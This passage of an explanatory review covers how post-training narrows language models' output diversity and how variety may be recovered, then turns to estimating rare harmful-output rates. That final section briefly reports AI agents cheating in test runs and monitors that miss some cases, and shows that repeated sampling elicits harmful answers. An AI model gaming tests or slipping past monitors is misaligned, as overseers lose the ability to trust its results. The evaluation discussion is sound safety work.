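The branching factor usually also fell as the text went on, in both base and post-trained models. Yang and colleagues attribute this to models conditioning on their own earlier words, and found that inserting unexpected text could raise the factor again. When they gave base models the first few words of a post-trained model's answer, such as "Sure", the branching factor dropped rapidly. This suggests that post-training mainly steers a model toward predictable continuations that already exist in the base model. Samanta and colleagues'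 random-choice experiments, in which a base model's answers depended heavily on the opening words, also suggest this.

Yang and colleagues put prompts for the post-trained models into those models' official chat format, so part of the difference in their comparison may come from the format rather than the weights.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues followed diversity through each stage of training in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a family of open models. Their 13 checkpoints are the base model and 12 models in three lineages:

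- **Think** (three checkpoints) reasons at length before it answers. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million worked examples by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
- **Instruct** (three checkpoints) answers directly. Its developers took the Think model after SFT and fine-tuned it again on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. DPO and RLVR followed here too.
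- **RL-Zero** (six checkpoints) went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards for different versions.

Karouzos and colleagues used 15 tasks covering summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested topics. They drew 16 outputs for each prompt, with about 500 prompts for most tasks, and removed the Think models' reasoning so that only final answers counted. The table shows changes in mean embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the tasks:

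| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Across the 15 tasks, the average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. On average, 16 answers from a post-trained model contained the equivalent of fewer than two completely different ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the final Think model scored 1.3.

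The model in the Instruct row started from the Think model after SFT, which retained only 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's own supervised fine-tuning raised this to 62%, which is direct evidence that supervised fine-tuning can widen a distribution as well as narrow it. DPO then removed much of the regained diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine where in training the loss of variety occurs, and they advise against building SFT data from only one or two teacher models. This is reasonable, since a model that learns to imitate two similar teachers has little variety to copy. But the lineages differ in more than the number of teachers. The Instruct data also leave out the reasoning and cover other skills, and retraining an already narrowed model may have its own effects. A direct test would fine-tune copies of one base model on equally large sets of examples,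 one set from two teachers and the other from ten.

They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Using the same setting for all models is the right way to isolate the effect of training. It also makes the loss look slightly smaller than a user would find it. At its recommended settings, the base model's average embedding distance was 0.368 instead of 0.323. The final Think model's average was about 0.117, which is 36% of the lower figure and 32% of the higher one. (The table gives 38% because it averages the percentages for each task.)

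#### Wording, meaning and opinion

The stories' wording became more varied while their meaning became less varied, with the Vendi Score falling from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in both lineages. The rise in the wording score may overstate how varied the post-trained models' wording is, because a base model that repeats phrases within a story also gets a low score. On programming problems and GSM8K, the wording score fell for Think.

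On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, the embedding distance fell by 78% in both lineages. The measure of logical content is above 1 when a model's answers contradict one another more than they agree. The final Think model scored 1.04, not far below the base model's 1.09, while the final Instruct model scored 0.95. So the drop in embedding distance may not mean that the models settled on one opinion. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect a range of views or just inconsistency.

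#### Answering without reasoning

To test whether reasoning before answering makes the Think models' answers more alike, Karouzos and colleagues made the models skip the reasoning by starting each answer with an empty reasoning section. They report that this recovered none of the lost diversity on any task, and conclude that the loss is in the weights.

Skipping the reasoning barely changed diversity on most tasks other than summarization, which supports the paper's conclusion. For summaries of Reddit posts, however, it doubled the final Think model's embedding distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For news summaries, the distance rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also got much worse. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as a judge, preferred Think's news summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without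 it. Some of the regained variety may therefore have come from mistakes.

### How much of the loss was unwanted variety?

If a base model gets half its answers wrong, each in a different way, training that eliminates the mistakes will harmlessly lower the diversity of its outputs. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers by measuring diversity twice, once among all 16 outputs and once among the correct ones only.

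Suppose the average distance between a base model's answers is 0.30, and the average distance between its correct answers is 0.20. After post-training, every answer is correct and the average distance is 0.10. Overall diversity has fallen by 0.20 and diversity among correct answers by 0.10, so half of the overall drop remains among correct answers and the other half came from removing errors.

They report that 83.4% of the drop persisted on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the figure was 38%. The averages they publish for each model imply higher figures for both. For the final Instruct model:

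| Benchmark | All outputs (base → Instruct) | Correct outputs (base → Instruct) | Share of drop that persists, from these averages | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% (all mathematics) |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | Under 10% |

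The final Think model's averages give 95% for IFEval and 65% for MBPP. Karouzos and colleagues may have combined the results differently, but the discrepancy changes the conclusion for MBPP. A figure of 38% would mean that most of the lost variety was in errors, while 62% or 65% would mean that most of it was among working programs.

The method may also underestimate real narrowing. Measuring the distance between correct outputs requires at least two of them, so each model's average covers only the problems it solved at least twice. For a weak base model, these are probably the easier problems, which may have fewer different solutions. If so, its correct answers look less varied than they would on the full set. This bias should be greatest on HumanEval, another set of Python problems, where only 18% of the base model's outputs were correct.

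A measure based on program structure also shows a larger drop on MBPP than on HumanEval, the two Python benchmarks. Among correct MBPP programs, the average structural distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, it stayed at 0.59 in Instruct and fell to 0.53 in Think.

Variety among correct answers isn't always useful. Someone who wants the answer to a school mathematics problem needs one good solution, and the final Think model solves 93% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. Variety helps when a user draws many answers and takes a majority vote. Voting over 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score to 80.4%, still well below Think's score, which rose by only 0.4 percentage points.

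A fairer comparison uses models that are equally accurate. On a set of algebra problems, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model without its reasoning each got about 49% right on one attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting added 15 points to its score, compared with 7 for Think.

### Counting only good outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety among bad outputs has little practical value, and count only outputs of sufficient quality. They took 108 programming problems and removed the goal from each, leaving only a description of the input. A model could then write any program that accepted such input. They drew 32 programs per prompt and ran each one on a set of test inputs. A program was valid if it returned something for every input without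 an error, and two valid programs counted as the same if they always returned the same values. One version of their measure, effective semantic diversity, is:

effective semantic diversity = number of different valid programs / number of programs sampled

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid and 7 of those are distinct, so its score is 7/32 ≈ 0.22. If a preference-trained model writes 28 valid programs out of 32, and 14 of those are distinct, it scores 14/32 ≈ 0.44. The preference-trained model repeats itself much more often but still produces twice as many distinct valid programs.

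This is roughly what happened with the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Tulu models. Shypula and colleagues express differences as effect sizes, where 0.8 or more counts as large and a positive number means that preference-trained models (those with DPO or reinforcement learning) scored higher than SFT models:

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid programs, or quality of stories | 0.97 | 2.36 |
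| Diversity, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| Semantic diversity among valid programs only | −1.31 | Not measured |

The last row agrees with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that correct outputs become more alike. Preference-trained models scored higher on effective diversity because they produced enough additional valid programs to outweigh the repetition. Post-trained models in general also scored higher than base models on this measure, for both programs and stories.

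The programming result calls for some caution because its diversity measure can reward invalid programs. To compare sets with different numbers of valid programs, Shypula and colleagues switched from counting programs to comparing pairs. Their formula gives a pair the maximum distance of 1 if both programs are valid and different, or if only one is valid. A model that wrote 16 copies of one valid program and 16 broken programs would score 0.52 for diversity (16 × 16 = 256 mixed pairs out of 496), although it had produced only one useful program. The formula for stories avoids this problem by multiplying the difference between two stories by the quality of both, but the story result depends on GPT-4.1 mini's judgments of quality and similarity.

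Which model does better also depends on the number of samples. With 32 attempts, a model that usually writes valid programs has a clear advantage. A less reliable model with a wider range could overtake it given 32,000 attempts and an automatic filter, because the more reliable model would start to run out of new programs. Shypula and colleagues' results therefore apply most directly to someone who wants a few dozen usable outputs, and may not hold for a researcher generating a large synthetic dataset.

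### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

At the RLVR optimum, correct answers keep their relative proportions. The clearest evidence that real training can depart from this comes from Olmo 3's Instruct lineage on GSM8K. During RLVR, accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, while the average distance between correct answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074. Removing errors can't explain that drop. However, DPO had just raised the distance from 0.098 to 0.137, so part of the drop reversed that increase.

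Elsewhere, RLVR had little effect on diversity or increased it. It slightly increased the Think models' diversity on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had already lost so much variety that it had little left to lose, and that training without a KL penalty allowed suppressed answers to reappear. They did not train a version with the penalty, so the second part of this explanation is untested.

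The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but they also improved much less, so this is weak evidence that RLVR alone does little harm to diversity. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model, so most had barely changed on this task. The version that improved most on HumanEval went from solving 1.6% of problems on one attempt to 66.5%. The embedding distance between all its outputs was slightly higher than the base model's (0.44 versus 0.41), but the distance between its correct programs was lower (0.07 versus 0.12). A measure of all outputs would therefore have missed some narrowing, unless the difference arose only because the two models solved different problems.

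A version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while one rewarded for code that passed tests kept 88%. Each comparison used only one model, so the results at best suggest that the type of reward affects diversity.

Diversity matters in RLVR mainly because a model that tries only one approach may never solve a hard problem, however many attempts it gets. Researchers test for this by counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts is correct. For the Instruct lineage, RLVR had these effects:

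| Benchmark | One attempt, before → after | Any of 16 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 51.4% → 70.8% | 81.6% → 81.2% |
| Geometry | 23.0% → 42.6% | 54.9% → 63.3% |

In algebra, the model became much more reliable without solving more problems in total. In geometry, it improved on both measures, so RLVR doesn't always trade range for reliability. Karouzos and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Yue and others in which base models overtook RLVR-trained models once both had many attempts. Sixteen attempts may be too few to show that effect.

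### What scores for single outputs would have reported

Karouzos and colleagues also scored outputs one at a time, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds of result for the same models:

| Task | Score for single outputs | Base | Think | Instruct | Vendi Score: base, Think, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Preferred to the base model's | – | 97.3% | 97.3% | 6.9, 2.6, 2.6 |
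| Contested topics (PRISM) | Preferred to the base model's | – | 93.7% | 91.0% | 4.6, 1.6, 1.6 |
| News summaries | Preferred to the reference summary | 47.7% | 97.8% | 95.4% | 3.2, 1.6, 1.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Correct | 56% | 93% | 80% | 2.1, 1.3, 1.5 |

Post-training was a great success on all four tasks, judging by the single-output scores. That may well be the right conclusion for someone who wants one story or one summary, although the preferences came from GPT-4.1 mini, not human readers. The scores don't reflect the drop of more than 60% in the variety of the stories.

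Win rates would also have been a misleading guide to which checkpoint to use. In the Instruct lineage, the share of stories preferred to the base model's rose from 93.1% after SFT to 96.9% after DPO and 97.3% after reinforcement learning. Over the same checkpoints, the Vendi Score, which measures variety, fell from 3.2 to 2.8 to 2.6, so a developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest win rate would have chosen the one with the least varied stories.

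## Whether lost variety can be recovered

Suppose two models both answer the weekend prompt with a walk every time. When a user adds that it is raining and asks for something to do indoors, one model suggests museums, baking and board games, but the other still suggests a walk. The first model has a narrow default that a user can override in a few words, while the second has lost the ability to change its answer to fit the request.

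A chart of answers to the original prompt would look the same for both models. To tell them apart, we need a second chart of answers to prompts that ask for different kinds of answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that much of the evidence of narrowing comes from neutral prompts. They call it default collapse when a model keeps to one perspective if the prompt doesn't specify any, and steerability loss when a model becomes harder to shift to another perspective with instructions.

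### Models trained towards one side of a question

Dierking and colleagues produced both effects on purpose. Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas, each with two reasonable answers. The dilemmas cover six dimensions on which Geert Hofstede compared national cultures, each with two opposite poles. For example, the choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open reflects how comfortable someone is with uncertainty.

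For each dimension, they fine-tuned one copy of a model towards each pole, which made 12 copies. They then tested the copies on questions they had held back, including every question about work or family:

- **Default.** The prompt gives no guidance. The score is the share of questions on which the model favours the pole it learned.
- **Steering.** The prompt describes one pole as a principle and tells the model to follow it. A question counts as a success only if the model follows the instructions for both poles.
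- **Recognition.** The prompt describes one pole and asks which answer expresses it. Again, the model has to be right for both poles.

A model that always picked the same answer would fail every steering and recognition question, and one that guessed would pass about a quarter of them. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning:

| | Before training | After training towards one pole | After further training on recognition |
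|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steering | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default starts at 50% because the average covers both poles of each dimension. After 48 of the roughly 1,300 to 1,500 training steps, the model already passed only 27% of the steering questions. The final losses were about as large for work and family, topics the training did not cover.

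DPO on GPT-4.1 mini is the clearest reason to draw a second chart. The default collapsed almost completely at every training strength, so a chart from neutral prompts would have looked nearly the same at the weakest and strongest settings. But steering stayed above 80% at the weakest setting and fell below 25% at the strongest.

With RLHF on Llama 3.1, the default depended on the strength of the KL penalty. The model favoured the trained pole on 52% of questions at a strength of 0.2 and on 92% at 0.001. At the weaker penalty, it still favoured that pole on 93% of questions when a quarter of the preference labels were reversed, and on 70% when 45% were reversed. These results roughly match what the formula for the optimum predicts for small majorities. The RLHF figures are less reliable than the others, though, because these models put less than half of their probability on the two answer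 letters that the test compares.

#### Was the ability really gone?

On most of the questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. Dierking and colleagues take this as a sign that the models mostly could not tell which answer the instruction called for, and that only a small share of failures came from refusing to give it.

However, a recognition score of 11% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the models had learned to pick the trained pole's answer whatever the question was, which would sharply lower both scores without erasing any knowledge. The free-text results support this reading. An automated judge rated each free-text answer on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully follows the instruction. For instructions to argue against the trained pole, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the models could still argue for the other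 side even though they failed 99% of the multiple-choice steering questions.

The repair is also consistent with this account. Recognition training contained no steering instructions, yet it restored steering after a small number of updates and left most of the default in place. Dierking and colleagues note that the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between near-identical tasks. The repair was uneven across the 12 copies. One went back to favouring the other pole by default, and another gave valid free-text answers only 21% of the time.

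A second experiment trained models towards the majority views of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans on survey questions. Steering fell from 46% to 31% but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so the two do not always change in the same direction.

This fine-tuning is a poor model of ordinary post-training because it rewarded one side of one disagreement and included no requests for the other. Companies train models on many objectives, including following varied instructions, which probably protects steerability, so the fall from 88% to 0.9% isn't an estimate for any deployed model. Some loss does seem to happen in practice, though. Dierking and colleagues cite work by Sorensen and others in which released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks.

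### Changing the prompt or the sampler

Researchers disagree about whether users can get variety back without retraining a model. Much of the disagreement comes from testing different interventions:

| Study | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Min-p sampling, which filters out improbable tokens | 81% of same-prompt pairs still had a similarity above 0.7 |
| Karouzos and colleagues | No reasoning before the answer | Little change, except in summaries |
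| Schaeffer and colleagues | Reworded prompts | The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers |
| Zhang, Yu and colleagues | Several answers per request, with probabilities | Poems kept 67% of the base model's diversity, up from 24% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without further training. Their experiment is too narrow to support this conclusion, because they removed the reasoning but used only one temperature and ordinary prompts. They did not test the changes that worked in the other studies.

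#### Temperature and min-p

Raising the temperature to recover variety also raises the probability of nonsense. Suppose a collapsed model suggests a walk with probability 0.993, baking bread with 0.004 and a museum with 0.003, and each suggestion starts with a different token. Another 50,000 tokens would make no sense at the start of an answer, and each has a probability of 10⁻⁸, for a total of 0.05%. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability before rescaling. This gives the walk a weight of about 1, bread and the museum a combined weight of about 0.12, and the nonsense tokens a combined weight of 50,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 5. About 82% of answers would therefore start with a nonsense token.

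Min-p sampling removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. With the fraction set to one tenth, it would remove the nonsense in this example, but also bread and the museum, leaving only walks. If the temperature were raised to 3 before filtering, bread and the museum would remain and the walk's share would fall to 77%. The filter can only remove options, so any gain in variety has to come from the higher temperature it makes usable.

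Jiang and colleagues found that answers stayed similar under min-p and took this as evidence that the remedy had to come from training, a conclusion they later softened. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampler's failure is weak evidence about other methods, and that Jiang and colleagues never showed that a change in training would work. They also cite their own group's reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's inventors, which found that min-p had no advantage in diversity over ordinary samplers. These are good objections to the inference, but they don't undermine the finding that answers stay similar under min-p.

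#### Asking for several answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which replaces a request such as "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and their probabilities. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is one particular joke when the prompt asks for a single joke and a spread of jokes when it asks for a distribution.

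One test of verbalized sampling used poems generated at each stage of training of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The base model's average embedding distance was 45.4%. With direct requests, this fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, but with verbalized sampling it stayed at around 30%. A different prompt could therefore recover much of the variety that seemed to disappear during DPO.

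People noticed the difference as well. They rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| A list with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list brought nearly all of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that asking for probabilities as well adds little. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 90% of them when asked for up to 50 answers, and 84% when asked for probabilities too. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 89% without probabilities and 90% with them.

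Variety within a list differs from variety between runs, because the earlier items are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them. If the model returned the same five jokes in every run, picking one at random would raise the effective number of jokes from one to five, but a user could never get a sixth. Zhang, Yu and colleagues pooled several lists for each prompt, so their scores include both kinds of variety. The method can also lower quality, although the loss was smaller for larger models. On factual questions such as naming a US state, nearly all the answers remained correct.

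#### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their metaphor prompts on the same 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective one told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés. In one model's embeddings, it raised the effective number of directions of variation from 17.4 to 28.9. This prompt also produced the shortest answers, so longer answers don't explain the gain.

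The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can make a model's most common idea less frequent, but weak evidence that it can bring back many others. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, but a change of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.39 or higher). The share of answers that the labelling model could not assign to any idea roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of those answers may have been original and others incoherent, but nobody rated their quality.

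*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that changing the sampling or the prompt was not enough to fix the narrow range of book reviews and computer programs. This is consistent with the gains above, which were also incomplete. Even with verbalized sampling, Tulu's poems lacked a third of the base model's diversity, though some of that missing diversity may have come from bad poems.

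### Many attempts at the same problem

A user could also try to recover rare answers by sampling many times. Repeated sampling is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found that base models overtook RLVR-trained ones when both had many attempts, a test known as pass@k, and concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and cannot exceed it.

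If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems. A base model solves easy ones 20% of the time and hard ones 0.1% of the time, and RLVR changes these rates to 90% and 0.001%:

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 49% | 82% |
| After RLVR | 45% | 50% | 50% |

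A test with 16 attempts would show the models as equal and miss the base model's advantage. The models' ranking can also change within 16 attempts. On HumanEval, Karouzos and colleagues found that the final Think model solved more problems than Instruct in one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer in 16 (95.7% against 98.2%).

A high score after many attempts doesn't necessarily reflect reasoning. Blind guessing would also achieve a success rate of 0.1% on a question with 1,000 possible answers. Yue and others' second argument avoids this problem. They report that the base models can already generate the reasoning that the RLVR models produce. But a language model gives every text some probability, so whether it can generate a piece of reasoning is a matter of degree. If training raised the chance of a correct proof from one in a million to one in two, most users would call that a new ability.

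*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that presents problems in a planned order. Both findings could be right for the methods tested. Yue and others' result covers training runs from early 2025 or before and does not set a limit on what reinforcement learning can do.

### Bringing back the base model

Someone who has both the base and post-trained versions of a model can use them together. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, BACo, that chooses which of the two writes each token. In the best version, the post-trained model handles punctuation and formatting. For all other tokens, the base model takes over when the probability of its most likely token is below a threshold, a sign that many continuations are plausible.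 Raising the threshold gives the base model more of the text and makes the outputs more varied.

On Jiang and colleagues' test, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a threshold at which BACo and min-p had the same automatic quality score, BACo put 15% of outputs below a similarity of 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p sampling. In a separate test, four human judges found BACo's outputs more diverse in 79% of comparisons on one collection of prompts and 64% on another, and also rated them higher for quality. However, the post-trained model's automatic quality score in that test was 5.93, while a Llama model had scored 7.62 at its default settings in an earlier pilot, so the judges may not have seen the post-trained model at its best.

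BACo's variety must come mostly from the base model, because the combined measure of diversity and quality fell from 0.474 to 0.014 when Wang and colleagues paired two post-trained models instead. Its success is therefore not evidence that post-trained models keep their variety. The method needs the base model's weights, so users can't apply it to most leading systems. High thresholds made some answers stop too early. Wang and colleagues also warn that more varied outputs could include more harmful ones unless developers add filters.

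### Training for variety

Developers can also include variety in the training objective. Dierking and colleagues propose choosing a target mix of perspectives and penalising the model for departing from it. If ordinary RLHF would give a perspective s the share p(s), and its target share is q(s), then its share at the new optimum is:

p*(s) ∝ p(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α

Here α runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the strength of the new penalty. If RLHF alone would split two views 98 to 2 and the target is an even split, α = 0.5 gives about 87 to 13 and α = 0.9 gives 60 to 40. The mix of answers within each view does not change, so a model that always made the same argument for a view would keep making it.

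The method's practical version matches the mix of responses to the target across all prompts on a topic, because estimating the mix for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet an even target with cross-input diversity but no per-input diversity, for example by always recommending a detailed plan for holidays and always recommending flexibility for weddings. In two preliminary trials, the method moved the mix closer to the target.

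*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which trains a model to give varied answers on request. During training, the model receives six copies of each prompt, each with an added instruction such as "You are role 1" or "You are role 2". Each answer is rewarded for its distance from the most similar of the other five, but only if a reward model scores it above a threshold. The threshold is the worst score among five answers by the original model, plus a fraction of the gap between their average and best scores. Without a role, the model is meant to behave normally. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the prompt collection of the same name, also trains models to vary their samples on demand, and reports that this keeps attempts at mathematics and programming problems diverse during later reinforcement learning.

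The table shows MoDA's effect on Qwen3-8B when it used the roles. The tests ask for answers to open-ended requests (NoveltyBench), hypotheses that explain data (HypoBench) and ideas for scientific papers (PreScience):

| Test | Reasoning first? | Embedding distance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | No | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| HypoBench | No | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| PreScience | No | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 |
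| NoveltyBench | Yes | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| HypoBench | Yes | 0.16 → 0.88 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| PreScience | Yes | 0.14 → 0.19 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

Quality fell in five of the six cases, usually by a little. The large fall on NoveltyBench came with a very large rise in diversity, which may have gone too far. On a set of chat prompts, the version that reasons first reached an average distance of 0.91. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, answers to unrelated prompts had a median distance of about 0.89. The two measurements used different embedding models, so they are not strictly comparable, but answers that far apart may no longer address the same request. *Forty Shades of Blue* gives no quality score for those chat answers. It instead lists the model's accuracy on general benchmarks without roles, which rose from 75.8% to 76.8%.

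In one published example, the original model was asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, and it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles produced six different books, including *The Great Gatsby*, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The answers are more varied, but most of them fit the question less well, and the model seems to have a new bias toward titles containing "night".

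## Estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs

Repeated sampling can produce a correct proof that a single attempt would miss, and it produces harmful answers in the same way. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 100,000 answers, a service that produces a billion answers a day will give them about 10,000 times daily. A harm rate is an average of yes-or-no labels, so the hard part is collecting enough outputs and labelling them accurately enough.

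### What a clean sample rules out

If each output is harmful with probability p, the chance that n independent outputs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who finds no harmful outputs can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of p ≈ 3/n. If 10,000 sampled outputs are all harmless, the bound is about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to about 300,000 harmful outputs in a billion.

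| True probability | Chance that 10,000 outputs include no example | Expected number in a billion outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1,000 |

A chart of 10,000 outputs will usually contain no examples of a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000, so an empty cell is almost no evidence that the model never produces that behaviour.

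A few failures give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Ten failures in 10,000 outputs give a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 18 in 10,000. To get the standard error down to a tenth of the estimate, an evaluator needs about 100 failures, which takes about a million outputs if the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

### Errors by the judge

Nobody can read a million outputs, so another language model, the judge, usually labels them. Suppose 0.01% of a model's outputs are harmful, and the judge flags all of these but also 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a million outputs, it will flag 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. The measured rate will be 0.11%, eleven times the true rate, and only one in eleven flagged outputs will be harmful.

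Subtracting the judge's false-positive rate works only if the evaluator knows that rate very accurately. If the evaluator knows only that it lies between 0.08% and 0.12%, the corrected estimate could be as high as 0.03% or below zero.

Having people check the flagged outputs is better, since reading 1,100 answers is feasible. NIST, the US standards agency, did this when it looked for cheating in records of AI agents' test runs. Its staff validated every reported case but warn that the tool may have missed others, which checking flags can't reveal. If a judge catches only half of the harmful outputs, the estimated rate will be half the true rate, however carefully people review the flags.

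To estimate how much a judge misses, evaluators need outputs they already know are bad. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's results as lower bounds. The examples people found may be easier to spot than the ones they missed, in which case this test overstates how much cheating the monitor catches.

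### Rare outputs and rare prompts

An average harm rate of 1 in 100,000 can arise in different ways. Every prompt might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, or one prompt in 100,000 might produce a harmful answer every time. In the first case, an evaluator could find the failure by sampling any prompt often enough. In the second, sampling an ordinary prompt a billion times would not reveal it, so the evaluator would need to try more prompts.

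A sample with no harmful outputs is weaker evidence of safety when many of the outputs come from the same prompt. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always elicits harm and the rest never do. An evaluator who draws 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts and finds no harm might claim an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of harmful outputs. That bound assumes the 10,000 outputs are independent, but repeated outputs for the same prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. There is a 90% chance that none of the 100 prompts is a harmful one (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), so the evaluator would usually report a bound well below the true rate of 10 in 10,000. With one output for each of 10,000 different prompts, the chance of missing the problem would be about 0.005%.

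### Sending the same request 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied rare outputs for individual prompts. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, none worded to get around the models' safety training. They first took one answer per request by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

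| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one greedy output | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B in the last column is roughly the share of requests with an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, since a request at that level has a 63% chance of being counted. It is not the rate at which the model produces harmful outputs, and it would keep rising with more samples.

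Judge errors could inflate the last column considerably. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. Olmo's result suggests that the judge is better than this, because a false-positive rate of about 2 in 100,000 would produce its 17.9% even if all its answers were harmless. The same rate would explain only about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. However, the judge may make more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

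The number of samples also changed the ranking. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. For example, suppose model A always gives harmful answers to 5% of requests and never to the rest. Model B always gives harmful answers to 1% and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so on another 70%. With one sample per request, A fails on 5% and B on about 1%. With 10,000 samples, A still fails on 5% but B fails on 71%. Model B is therefore safer unless someone is willing to repeat a request many times.

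### Importance sampling

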